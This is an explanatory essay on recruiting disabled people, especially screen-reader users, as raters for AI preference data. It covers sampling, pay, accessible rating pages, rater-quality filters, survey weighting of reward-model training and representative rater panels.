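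*Whither RDS?*, a study of recruiting marijuana users, recommends referral for groups connected by social networks and venue-based sampling for groups concentrated in particular places. In venue-based sampling, the developer lists the places and times that members gather, such as classes at a rehabilitation centre, then picks some at random and invites everyone there. The developer also asks people how often they come, because someone who attends weekly is about four times as likely to be there on a given day as someone who attends monthly.

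Recruiters can also use online accessibility forums as venues, which costs much less than visiting physical ones. But recruiters who contact only people who post will miss those who just read, and many members of the group never use a forum. Forum users may also be unusually interested in technology, which matters if they will be judging technical instructions.

Recruiting through a disability organisation is simpler. The organisation sends its members an invitation and can answer their questions about the work. It needs a reason to trust the developer, and the developer should pay it for its time. The developer can't calculate anyone's chance of selection, because it doesn't know who read the invitation or passed it on.

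For *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) used Prolific to recruit 130 disabled people in the United States and some of their 45 disabled participants in India. To find people who could rate comments in Hindi, they used personal contacts, social media and two Indian organisations, Vision Empower and Enable India.

Recruiting in India as well as the United States changed the results. American participants rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.3 out of 10 for ableism, while Indian participants rated it 1.6 and tended to see such remarks as encouraging. A developer that recruited only Americans would have concluded that disabled people dislike such praise. The Indian participants' ratings were similar in English and Hindi, which suggests that the recruiting method didn't cause the difference between the countries. However, 45 people are too few to be sure.

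### How many disabled raters AI projects have recruited

Smith and colleagues ran two studies, each with only about 15 to 18 people for each type of disability. The first paid $4.50 for a survey that took 18 minutes on average, or about $15 an hour, plus up to $4 for people who needed longer. Users of assistive technology, including blind participants, received this bonus more often. The second study paid $6 for 20 minutes, plus up to $2.

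Screen-reader users may work more slowly because they listen to each answer, so it is important to pay them for the extra time. At a fixed rate per comparison, a screen-reader user who takes twice as long as a sighted rater earns half as much per hour and is more likely to quit. Some people on disability benefits must also keep their earnings below a limit, so they may prefer a small amount of work to a large batch.

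*DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms in language models, relied on far fewer people. Its four annotators had experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision, as well as professional expertise in areas such as accessibility. Two of them labelled each of 525 answers as harmful or safe, in sessions of at most 60 to 90 minutes. They disagreed on 143 answers, and a fifth person, who had experience of testing AI systems for flaws, settled the labels for those.

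Four experts can spot problems that hundreds of other raters would miss, but they can't show how common an opinion is among disabled people. If labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, the experts' 1,050 labels give an estimate about as precise as 39 independent labels would. None of these projects recruited close to 400 people with the same type of disability, so a developer that wants that many would probably have to recruit through several platforms and organisations.

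### Volunteer pools and selection probabilities

Survey researchers care about selection probabilities because they determine how many people each respondent represents. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection represents 1,000 people. If the developer screened one stratum at twice the rate of another, it can give each person from that stratum half the weight of a person from the other.

Screening, stratified sampling, two-phase sampling and combined lists all give people a known probability of selection, as long as the developer starts from lists that cover the population. Refusals weaken this advantage even in the best surveys. With referral and venue sampling, the developer can only estimate the probabilities, using what people report about their contacts or visits. With volunteers, the probabilities are unknown.

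Nearly all preference data come from people who volunteer to take part. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, point out that labelling platforms recruit much as opt-in surveys do, by letting people sign themselves up. They cite research showing that these workers are younger and better educated than the general population but have lower incomes. Sampling randomly from a platform's participants gives each of them a known chance of selection, but the chance that a person joined the platform in the first place remains unknown.

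Self-selection biases the results when the group members who join a platform want different answers from those who don't. Suppose 20% of screen-reader users are experts, and 80% of experts prefer a bare list of keystrokes, compared with 40% of the others. In the whole group, 48% prefer the bare list. If experts are four times as likely to join the platform, they make up half of its screen-reader users, and the developer measures 60%. Recruiting 4,000 of these users instead of 400 would still give 60%.

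Random recruitment doesn't guarantee better answers, however. Eckman and colleagues reproduce a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison of surveys with 20 official benchmarks, in which the best opt-in sample was off by an average of 5.8 points and Pew's own randomly recruited panel by 7.8. But these averages describe the general population, and errors could be much larger for a group as small as screen-reader users.

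How closely a sample must resemble the group depends on what the developer wants to learn. A developer estimating the share of members who prefer a bare list needs a representative sample. To teach a reward model which instructions work in which screen reader, the sample should be varied more than proportionate, and volunteers with unusual setups are especially valuable. The recruiting methods in this section are useful for both purposes, but the formulas for weights and margins of error apply to volunteers only under extra assumptions.

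To recruit a varied sample, the developer can set targets, such as a minimum number of members who use each screen reader, who lost their sight late in life, or who have little experience with computers. These targets improve coverage but don't make the sample representative, because the proportions within a rare group are seldom known.

### What 400 members would change

Recruiting more members of a rare group makes it much less likely that some needs go unrecorded. If 2% of members use a particular screen reader, the chance that at least one of ten recruits uses it is 18%. With 400 recruits, the chance is over 99.9%.

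It also makes the group's preferences much easier to estimate. If one comparison in fifty concerns operating software, as in the first section, 400 members would supply 400 labels on that subject instead of ten. If 90% of those favoured the keyboard steps, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 93%, provided each label came from a different member.

After recruiting members, the developer has to give them the right comparisons. According to Eckman and colleagues, each item in machine learning usually gets about three labels. At that rate, if 1% of raters are members and the developer assigns work at random, only about 3% of items will have a label from a member. So questions about using software should go to members first.

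Recruiting more members doesn't by itself stop the group from being outvoted. Suppose the 400 members join the 990 other raters from the earlier example and everyone makes 50 comparisons. Members then supply 29% of the labels, but the pooled preference for the table is still 52.7%. If the developer reweights the labels to match each group's share of the population, that preference returns to 69.4%.

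Nor does recruitment fix mismeasurement, and it can't supply a usable answer when neither candidate works for members.

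## Writing prompts, candidate answers and tasks that let members express their needs

A blind rater may have to choose between two answers they can't use, such as "click the gear icon" and a table that also says to click it. They may pick the first because it is shorter. The reward model then learns something about length from that label, but nothing about the rater's need for keyboard instructions.

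In the running example, members strongly prefer a list of keyboard steps, but they can choose it only if it is one of the candidates. If the language model produces such a list 2% of the time, about 4% of pairs will include one. If 400 members supply 400 labels on operating software, only about 16 of those labels will compare the list with something else. If the model never produces the list, even 4,000 members will supply no such labels. The reward model might still score a keyboard list highly by extrapolating from other answers, but no member's choice would support that score. Reinforcement learning can't make the model start producing the list either, because it only changes the odds of answers that the model already sometimes produces.

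### Prompts from members' own use

Developers who write all the prompts themselves will mostly ask about situations they know. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the raters wrote the others, as well as every later message in the conversation.

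A rare group needs both its members' own prompts and shared ones. Members' own prompts bring in problems the developer wouldn't have thought of. Shared prompts let the developer compare members with other raters on the same question, which PRISM doesn't allow. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. If 400 members each used ten of their 50 comparisons on a common set of 200 prompts, 20 members would judge each one. When 18 of the 20 choose the same answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all members who would choose it runs from about 68% to 99%, so a single prompt can reveal a strong preference.

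Prompts that people invent for a study may be artificial. It is better to ask members for questions they have already put to an assistant, or to have them write one down whenever they get stuck during an ordinary week. Online forums can also help. *Unheard and Misunderstood* (2025), a bachelor's thesis by Mockaitytė, cites a study of how neurodivergent people on Reddit use language models. In most of the discussions among people with ADHD, they expressed frustration at how hard it was to write a prompt that got the answer they wanted. Developers should therefore keep members' prompts as written, since tidying them would hide some of this difficulty.

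Past conversations don't include questions that people stopped asking because the assistant never helped. The developer should ask members about those separately. It should also keep prompts that don't mention a screen reader, because members who use one often won't mention it in real use.

### Candidate answers that differ where members care

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling one language model several times or by sampling several models. Zhang and colleagues tested how much these answers vary. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers. One was a default answer from the language model Llama 3.3, and the researchers had prepared the other three to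 differ in values. For example, one might draw on religious tradition, another might be secular, and the third might balance the two. For other prompts, the answers contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security.

People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the default. The lack of variety is still a problem for collecting preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one, and 30% included one that stressed security. Raising the models' randomness setting didn't reliably help.

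Zhang and colleagues got more variety by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that stressed security rose to 53%. If independently sampled answers each had the same chance of being traditional, the 15% figure would imply a chance of about 4% per answer, and reaching 60% would take about 23 answers instead of four.

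To measure the effect on training, the researchers also paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of candidates: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, repeated samples from one model, and deliberately different answers from the same model. GPT-4o picked the answer that better fitted a particular value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. Models trained on either of the first two sets expressed the value better than the original Llama models only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. Models trained on the deliberately different answers did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

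GPT-4o supplied the labels and judged the results, so these win rates don't show whether people would like the trained models. But they are good evidence that the candidate answers matter, because the judge and training methods were the same for all three sets.

When requesting candidate answers, the developer has to name the differences that matter to the group, using what members have said about structure and devices. A request for diverse values probably wouldn't produce a list of keyboard steps. The developer could request one answer that uses only the keyboard, one that names the icon and lists the keystrokes, and one for voice control. Adding a default answer, as Community Alignment does, would show how the specialised answers compare with what members get now. The answers should be about equally long where possible, because if the keyboard list is always the shortest, the reward model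 may learn to favour short answers rather than keyboard steps.

This method works only if the model can write a suitable answer when asked. Zhang and colleagues argue that models know about different values but don't express them by default. Models are less likely to know about assistive technology, as the invented Braille shortcuts showed, so four varied answers could contain four wrong shortcuts. In such cases, the developer needs answers from software manuals, accessibility helplines or members themselves. Even an answer that works can be outvoted once it is among the candidates.

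### Forms of feedback

| Form of feedback | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | A ranking, with little effort | Doesn't show whether either answer is usable |
| Ratings on separate qualities | Separates, for example, tone from whether the steps work | More questions for each answer |
| Written reasons | Needs that the developer didn't ask about | Slow to write and to interpret |
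| Edits | An answer that the model didn't produce | Takes time and expertise |
| "Neither is usable" | A minimum standard | Doesn't show what would work |

Choosing between two answers demands the least from raters. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Gao, Johnson and colleagues asked people with intellectual disabilities to choose between two simplified German texts in a web app that the researchers had designed to require little mental effort. They then trained language models on these choices with DPO. They point out that people with intellectual disabilities usually join such projects only at the end, to evaluate a system that developers rarely change in response.

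People may also choose a text because it looks easy, even if they don't understand it. Comprehension questions and reading speed can help detect this. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) compares both measures with difficulty ratings.

Mockaitytė notes that a forced choice gives raters no way to reject both answers. Suppose 60% of members prefer "click the gear icon" to the table, but 85% would say that neither is usable. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the 60%, so it scores the click instruction 0.41 higher than the table, and training makes that instruction more likely. If the page offers a "neither is usable" button, the developer can leave this pair out of training and write new candidates for the prompt. Members should still be able to say which answer they prefer, because one bad answer may be easier to adapt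 than the other.

An "unsure" button is for members who can't yet judge an answer. For example, a member may not know whether a shortcut works until they try it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend offering this option and not penalising raters for using it. They also recommend asking about specific qualities, because "helpful" can mean informative to one person, supportive to another and practical to a third. For the notification settings, "Could you carry out these steps?" is much clearer than asking whether the answer is helpful. Separate questions can also show why an answer won, as Smith and colleagues' question about agreement did.

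In Community Alignment, raters explained 44% of their choices. With a reason such as "the first is shorter, but I can't click anything", a developer would not misread the label. Zhang and colleagues cite a method for using such explanations in DPO. But typing is hard for some people with motor impairments or dyslexia, so the developer should also accept spoken reasons.

Editing is the most direct way to get an answer the model never produces. If a member replaces an instruction to click with keystrokes that work, the original and edited answers form a new training pair. A few experienced members could edit answers, and many others could then compare the results. The developer shouldn't assume the edited version is better, since one person's fix may not work with another person's screen reader.

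### Whether ratings record preferences

People can answer even a clear question without having a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

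It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. In one count, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points for 20% of similar PRISM items. In another count, with a much larger pool of items, the figure was 55%. Either way, few people have a real preference between two polite greetings, so a developer shouldn't spend the time of scarce members on comparing them.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters, about half of the total, flipped the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To get this kind of result, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and compared draws from all raters with draws from the more consistent half.

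This is evidence that a label from five people can depend heavily on who they are. It doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves reward models. Using only the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. They don't report how many would flip with a random half, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from inconsistency.

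They also say filtering shifts the average harm rating by 13.2 points. That figure is the difference between the two halves' averages, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

### Filters that remove sincere members

In the filtering analysis, an inconsistent rater isn't necessarily someone who answers the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated

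inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected among random prompts that the same person rated

This ratio can be high because a rater draws sharp distinctions within a theme. Among prompts about medicines, for example, a blind rater may see no harm in a question about telling tablets apart by touch, but great harm in one about hiding tablets in someone's food. Another rater may find every question about tablets moderately worrying. The second rater looks more consistent, but the first is just as sincere and probably better informed. Filtering on this ratio could therefore remove the people whose knowledge the developer needs.

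Nobody has shown that it does so for disabled people. Age, gender, politics and other traits explained little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, but the analysis didn't include disability. It covered 97 raters, so if 1% of them used screen readers, that would be about one person.

Filters that compare raters' choices with an expected answer are more clearly dangerous. Suppose a vendor gives every rater 20 test comparisons and drops anyone who chooses the expected answer fewer than 15 times. In 15 of the comparisons, one answer is plainly better, and each rater chooses it 90% of the time. The other five concern layout, and the vendor expects raters to choose the table. As before, members choose the table 10% of the time and other raters choose it 70% of the time. About 94% of the other raters would pass, but only 37% of members would. A group that made up 1% of raters before the filter would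 make up 0.4% of those who passed.

The vendor could avoid this by testing raters only on pairs with an answer that is wrong for everyone, such as a reply to a different question. It could also give raters some comparisons twice to check their consistency. A member who always prefers the keyboard steps would pass that check no matter how many others disagreed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, at least 20 items apart, and say that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. Their example has 2,000 items per rater, but someone who makes 50 comparisons would see only two to four repeats at that rate, far too few to justify excluding them. The developer could still combine the repeats from all 400 members to check how reliable their labels are as a group.

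A rater may also be inconsistent because their condition fluctuates or because the page doesn't work properly with their software. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing flagged raters before excluding anyone. For a rare group, the developer should also count how many members each filter removes and look at the reasons those people gave for their choices.

Some members never reach these checks because a platform's reputation system has already excluded them. For *Accessible Crowdwork?* (2015), Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues surveyed 631 disabled adults and interviewed 17 people, including disabled crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. They found that the way tasks are organised can exclude disabled workers and may damage their reputation scores. Recruiting only workers with excellent records could therefore exclude people whose scores fell because earlier tasks were inaccessible.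 Mockaitytė notes that Anthropic's early raters had Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, which Amazon grants based on past work.

### Rating pages that members can use

In *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem* (2017), Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham used an automated checker on 100 survey tasks from Mechanical Turk. Only two met the lowest level of the international web accessibility guidelines. In 95, the checker found controls that didn't give assistive software the information it needs, such as what a menu is for. A sighted rater can see "Answer A" beside a button, but a screen reader may announce only "radio button", so a blind rater can't tell which answer the button selects.

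In 56 surveys, missing submit buttons could also hinder people who rely on a keyboard, including many with motor impairments. The researchers manually tested 12 transcription tasks and found five that required a mouse. Some of these barriers were unrelated to the work itself. For example, deaf people could transcribe images, but three of the image transcription tasks required a mouse, which would exclude deaf people who can't use one.

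The survey results may overstate the problem, because an error flagged by an automated check doesn't always stop someone from finishing a task, and the pages surveyed are now old. But outsiders can't easily check whether newer rating pages are better. Swaminathan and colleagues chose Mechanical Turk partly because it was one of the few marketplaces where anyone with an account could inspect the tasks.

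*Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) describes a survey of 1,097 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 181 reported a disability. Among those 181, 40% said they struggled to finish tasks in time more often than "sometimes", and 38% said they needed another person's help that often. Both problems were more common than among other workers. The survey didn't include people who can't use the site at all, so the barriers for disabled people in general are probably worse. A helper may also influence which answer the rater chooses, so the data could misrepresent the rater's preference.

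*Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk* (2021) surveyed 1,000 workers and found that time limits and the way tasks are presented often don't accommodate disabled workers' needs, which sometimes causes anxiety.

There is less evidence on which changes help. Rechkemmer and Yin checked their own surveys against the accessibility guidelines and asked respondents to report any problems. No one reported trouble accessing or completing the surveys, although anyone who couldn't finish had no chance to report it. For a follow-up survey, they paid $5 for the first 20 minutes and $1.25 for every five minutes after that. The average respondent took 26 minutes and some took almost an hour, but the extra payments kept even the slowest respondents' pay at about $15 an hour.

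Autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities may need a different kind of support. A11y Paradise's *Introducing People with ASD to Crowd Work* summarises a six-week study in which three autistic adults, who also had other conditions such as intellectual disability or ADHD, tried several kinds of online task. The researchers measured the participants' speed and accuracy, then designed a support tool around the difficulties they saw. The sample is too small to show which tasks suit autistic raters in general, but watching a few members work through a draft of the rating page would be an easy way to find its worst faults.

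On a preference-rating page, each answer should have its own heading so that screen-reader users can jump between answers, and each button's label should identify the answer it selects. Training videos need captions for deaf raters. The page should also keep the assistant's usual formatting code. If the page turns a list coded as a list into plain text, blind raters will judge a worse answer than the one users would receive.

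Showing four candidates instead of two makes it more likely that one will suit the member, but listening to them takes longer. At 200 words a minute, four 150-word answers take three minutes, so 50 sets would take two and a half hours without replays. A developer could instead generate four different answers, give each member two of them, and vary the pairs so that the group as a whole compares all four.

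## Weighting the data to match the population

A developer that includes 200 screen-reader users in a pool of 1,000 raters gives them 20% of the votes, although they make up only 1% of users. Survey researchers face the same mismatch when they oversample a small group or when some people are more likely to respond than others. They correct it with weights, which make some people's answers count more than others'.

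Weighting can give each group influence over the reward model in proportion to its share of the population. But a rare group's share is tiny, so the majority's preferences can still outweigh the group's when they conflict.

### Post-stratification and raking

In post-stratification, the developer sorts raters into categories and gives everyone in a category the same weight:

weight = category's share of the population / category's share of the raters

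Screen reader users make up 1% of users and 20% of the 1,000 raters, so each of these 200 raters gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05. Each of the other 800 raters gets 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.2375. The weights add up to 10 for the screen reader users and 990 for the others, as if only ten of the 1,000 raters used screen readers.

To correct for several characteristics at once, the developer needs to know the population share of every combination, such as women over 65 who use screen readers, and to have at least one rater in each. With two genders, six age groups and four regions, screen-reader users alone fall into 48 categories, so ten such raters would leave at least 38 empty. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) warn in *balance*, a paper on Meta's survey-weighting software, that categories with very few respondents can give a handful of people very large weights.

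Raking needs only the overall share for each characteristic. Suppose 20% of users are 65 or over, compared with 10% of raters, and that the 10% is the same among raters who use screen readers and those who don't. The developer first applies the weights of 0.05 and 1.2375, which correct the share of screen-reader users. It then doubles the weight of every older rater and multiplies every younger rater's weight by 0.8 / 0.9. One round is enough here because the second step doesn't change the share of screen-reader users. If it did, the developer would repeat both steps until the weights stopped changing.

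Raking matches both totals but can still get the combination wrong. In this example, people aged 65 or over end up with 20% of the screen-reader users' votes, which is half of what they should have if they really make up 40% of that group. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against raking for conclusions about a subgroup when the shares of the combinations are available, but for a rare group they often aren't.

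### How a weight enters the loss

Without weights, the training program minimises the average of −ln P, where P is the reward model's probability for the choice that the rater made. With weights, it minimises

loss = Σ w × (−ln P) / Σ w

where the sums run over all comparisons and w is the weight of the rater who made each one. A label with a weight of 0.05 pulls on the model's parameters one-twentieth as hard as a label with a weight of 1. The fitted score gap is still ln(p / (1 − p)), but p is now the weighted share of raters who chose answer A. In the running example, where A is the table of options and B the list of keyboard steps, 200 members and 800 others give an unweighted preference for the table of 58% and a gap of 0.32. The weights return these to 69.4% and 0.82.

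This calculation assumes that every rater makes the same number of comparisons. Suppose ten of 1,000 raters use screen readers, take twice as long, and make 25 comparisons each while everyone else makes 50. The group then supplies only 0.5% of the comparisons. Dividing each rater's weight by their number of comparisons brings the group's share back to 1%.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also suggests using weights in the loss, but to make inconsistent raters count for less. A developer that does both should calculate the population weights last. Otherwise, if the rating page works badly with the group's software and the resulting inconsistency halves its members' average weight, the group's share of the total weight falls to about 0.5% again.

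Large weights also make training uneven, because the model is updated after each small batch of comparisons. Suppose only two of the 1,000 raters are members of the rare group, each with a weight of 5. About 94% of batches of 32 comparisons will then contain no label from either of them, and when one appears, it will carry 14% of the batch's total weight. A developer can cap large weights to make training more even, but a cap of 3 would cut the group's share of the total weight from 1% to 0.6%.

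### Two hundred members or two

An estimate with unequal weights is usually less precise, because it relies more heavily on some people than on others. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the loss:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

Here n is the number of raters and the sums run over raters. With 200 members, the design effect is 1,000 × (200 × 0.05² + 800 × 1.2375²) / 1,000² = 1.23, so the 1,000 raters give about as precise an overall estimate as 816 equally weighted ones. Multiplying this by the design effect from repeated labels by the same rater, 5.9 in the earlier example, gives a combined design effect of 7.2, so the 50,000 labels are worth about 6,900 independent ones.

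Now suppose the rating page discourages blind people from taking part, and only two do. Each gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.002 = 5, and everyone else gets about 0.99. The design effect is just 1.03, which looks better than 1.23, but with only two people, the group's measured preference for the table can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If each person has a 10% chance of choosing the table over the keyboard steps, the probabilities of those results are 81%, 18% and 1%, respectively.

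| Members among 1,000 raters | Weight of each member | Weight of each other rater | Design effect | Expected preference for the table before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 67.0% | 69.4% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 58.0% | 69.4% |
| 500 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 40.0% | 69.4% |

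The design effect is the same whether the sample includes two members of the group or 50, because it describes the estimate for all users, to which the group contributes only 1%. A developer should therefore also report the number of members. To estimate the group's own preferences, the developer would use only the members' labels and weight them equally, so 200 members would still count as 200.

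The last column shows why correct weights serve only the first of the three aims, a proportional vote. Even if both members chose the table, the pooled preference would rise only to 70.3%. Weighting adds no information about members' preferences and can't guarantee that an answer works. Producing a tie would still require the fiftyfold weight calculated earlier, which may be justified but deliberately gives the group more than its share.

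Training can also amplify the majority's preference, since optimisation nearly eliminates the losing answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating from the comparisons what share of people hold each preference, then training the model to give answers in those proportions. In the running example, the model might give the keyboard steps about 31% of the time. But if the prompt doesn't reveal who needs them, a blind user would still get the table in the other 69% of replies.

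### Which population to match

In a keynote, Eckman (2025) listed the choice of population as an open question in weighting training data. For an assistant, the obvious population is all its users, but that is a poor choice for some prompts.

Suppose the developer follows the earlier advice to send questions about using software to members first. Nine members and one other rater then judge answers to a prompt that mentions a screen reader. Without weights, the expected preference for the table is 16%, so the keyboard steps win. With weights of 0.05 for each member and 1.2375 for the other rater, that one rater outweighs all nine members, and the preference for the table rises to 54%. It would be better to match the raters to the people who send such prompts. If nine in ten of those people use screen readers, as in the earlier example, the raters already match them and need no weights.

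Official population figures can also differ from one another. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million synthetic Korean profiles with several official counts by sex, age and province. The largest difference in any subgroup's share was 1.81 percentage points against the April 2026 resident register and 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. An error of 1.81 points matters little for a large group, but it is larger than the entire share of a group that makes up 1% of the population. For disabled people, the official share also depends heavily on how the survey defines disability.

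### Copying labels instead of weighting them

The most direct test of survey weights on labelled training data is a simulation by Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They calculate post-stratification weights, scale them up and round them to whole numbers, then copy each label that many times, so a label with a weight of 2 appears twice. The developer can then use its ordinary training program, because the copies replace the weights.

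The data consisted of 3,000 tweets, each labeled 12 times as offensive or not. Half of a hypothetical population was less likely to call a tweet offensive (type A), and the other half was more likely to (type B). Each type's probability differed from the original by 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six labels of each type per tweet. Removing three B labels left six A and three B, with weights of 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying these weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the method copies each B label once.

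Eckman and colleagues then trained a language model on each dataset to predict the share of people who would call a tweet offensive. With the unbalanced data, the model's error grew as the two types became more different, but with the copied labels it stayed close to the error with the representative data. The F1 score, which measures how well the model sorts tweets into offensive and inoffensive, hardly differed between datasets. As with reward models, a measure of right and wrong answers can fail to show a change in whose views the model reflects.

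Copying improved neither measure for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of labels. It looked more promising on tweets that divided people fairly evenly, so it may have failed on hate speech because positive labels were scarce. The researchers also drew each dataset only once, so small differences between the models are hard to interpret.

The copies add no information. By Kish's formula, the 12 labels per tweet in the adjusted data are equivalent to only eight independent ones. Copying is also a clumsy way to make an oversampled group count for less. If 200 of 1,000 raters belonged to the group, the developer would keep one copy of each member's labels and 25 copies of everyone else's, turning 50,000 labels into about a million. Weighting the loss has the same effect without the extra data.

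A bigger limitation for rare groups is that type B made up half the simulated population. When the types differed by 60 points, having too few B labels shifted the average by up to 15 points, so there was a large error to correct. But if a 1% group differs from everyone else by 60 points, leaving it out shifts the average by only 0.6 points, which is the difference between 70.0% and 69.4% in the running example.

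Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used for the weights are related to the labels. In their simulation this was true by design, since type was the only source of systematic disagreement. The characteristic must also be related to who takes part. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, set out the four possibilities for surveys in which some people don't respond:

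| Does the characteristic predict who takes part? | Does it predict their answers? | Effect on bias | Usual effect on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | None |
| Yes | No | None | Increases |
| No | Yes | None | Decreases |
| Yes | Yes | Usually decreases | Decreases |

Screen-reader use strongly predicts whether someone prefers a table or keyboard steps, but it may be unrelated to which of two poems they like. If it is unrelated, giving 200 members a weight of 0.05 on poems only discards most of the information in their choices. Little and Vartivarian suggest weighting only the outcomes for which weighting reduces the estimated total error. A developer could likewise apply the weights only to subjects on which members choose differently from other users.

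### Representative panels of raters

Choosing a representative panel is an alternative to weighting everyone. The idea comes from citizens' assemblies, which bring together people chosen by lottery, or sortition, to discuss public policy. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) explain that organisers usually invite thousands of people at random and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often, so the panel has to meet quotas, for example 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

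Many panels can meet the same quotas. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, assigns a probability to each possible panel, then draws a panel at random using those probabilities. It sets the probabilities so that the volunteer least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. In nine of ten real cases, an older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. With LEXIMIN, everyone had at least 26% of the chance they would have had in a lottery without quotas.

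With a single quota, the lottery gives the same result as post-stratification. Suppose two of 1,000 volunteers use screen readers, and a panel of 100 must include exactly one of them. Each of the two has a 50% chance of selection, compared with 9.9% for everyone else. Post-stratification would give the two groups weights of 5 and 0.99, which have the same ratio of about 5 to 1.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply LEXIMIN to preference data and call the result DemPO. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age to match US adults, and drew panels of 145 from the raters in PRISM, the dataset of conversations described earlier. Their method has two versions. The Hard Panel trains a model only on the choices of one panel. The Soft Panel uses all 1,394 raters and weights each by π,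 their chance of selection:

Soft Panel loss = Σ π × L / Σ π

where L is a rater's average loss over all their comparisons. Since each rater appears in a randomly drawn panel with probability π, the Soft Panel loss equals the average of the Hard Panel loss over all the panels that the lottery could draw.

Sana and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed a constitution that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on the full, unweighted data 61.8% of the time. The Soft Panel model beat that same baseline 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%.

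Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters make a model better reflect the public's values. But if the panel's demographic mix caused the Hard Panel's advantage, the Soft Panel should have gained much of it too, because it is weighted to match the same mix. The two models could still differ somewhat, since a single panel can differ from the average panel, but the difference is large enough to suggest that something besides demographic mix contributed.

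One candidate is repetition. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller datasets went through training many more times.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Approximate passes through the data | Average number of the other four models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
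| All data, no weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

Apart from the small difference between the two models trained on all the raters, the ranking follows the number of passes exactly. Sana and colleagues considered a related explanation, that the models trained on less data had changed more. They retrained those models for fewer steps until the size of the change matched, and the ranking stayed the same. But training still passed over the Hard Panel data about 12 times, compared with twice for the full data. A better control would be to train models in the same way on several panels of 145 raters drawn without quotas. If those models did as well as the Hard Panel model, the quotas would not explain its advantage.

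The panel's membership is another reason to doubt that the gain came from representing Americans more accurately. Only 56 of its 145 raters were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK. Yet its model beat the one trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time when judged by a constitution that Americans had written.

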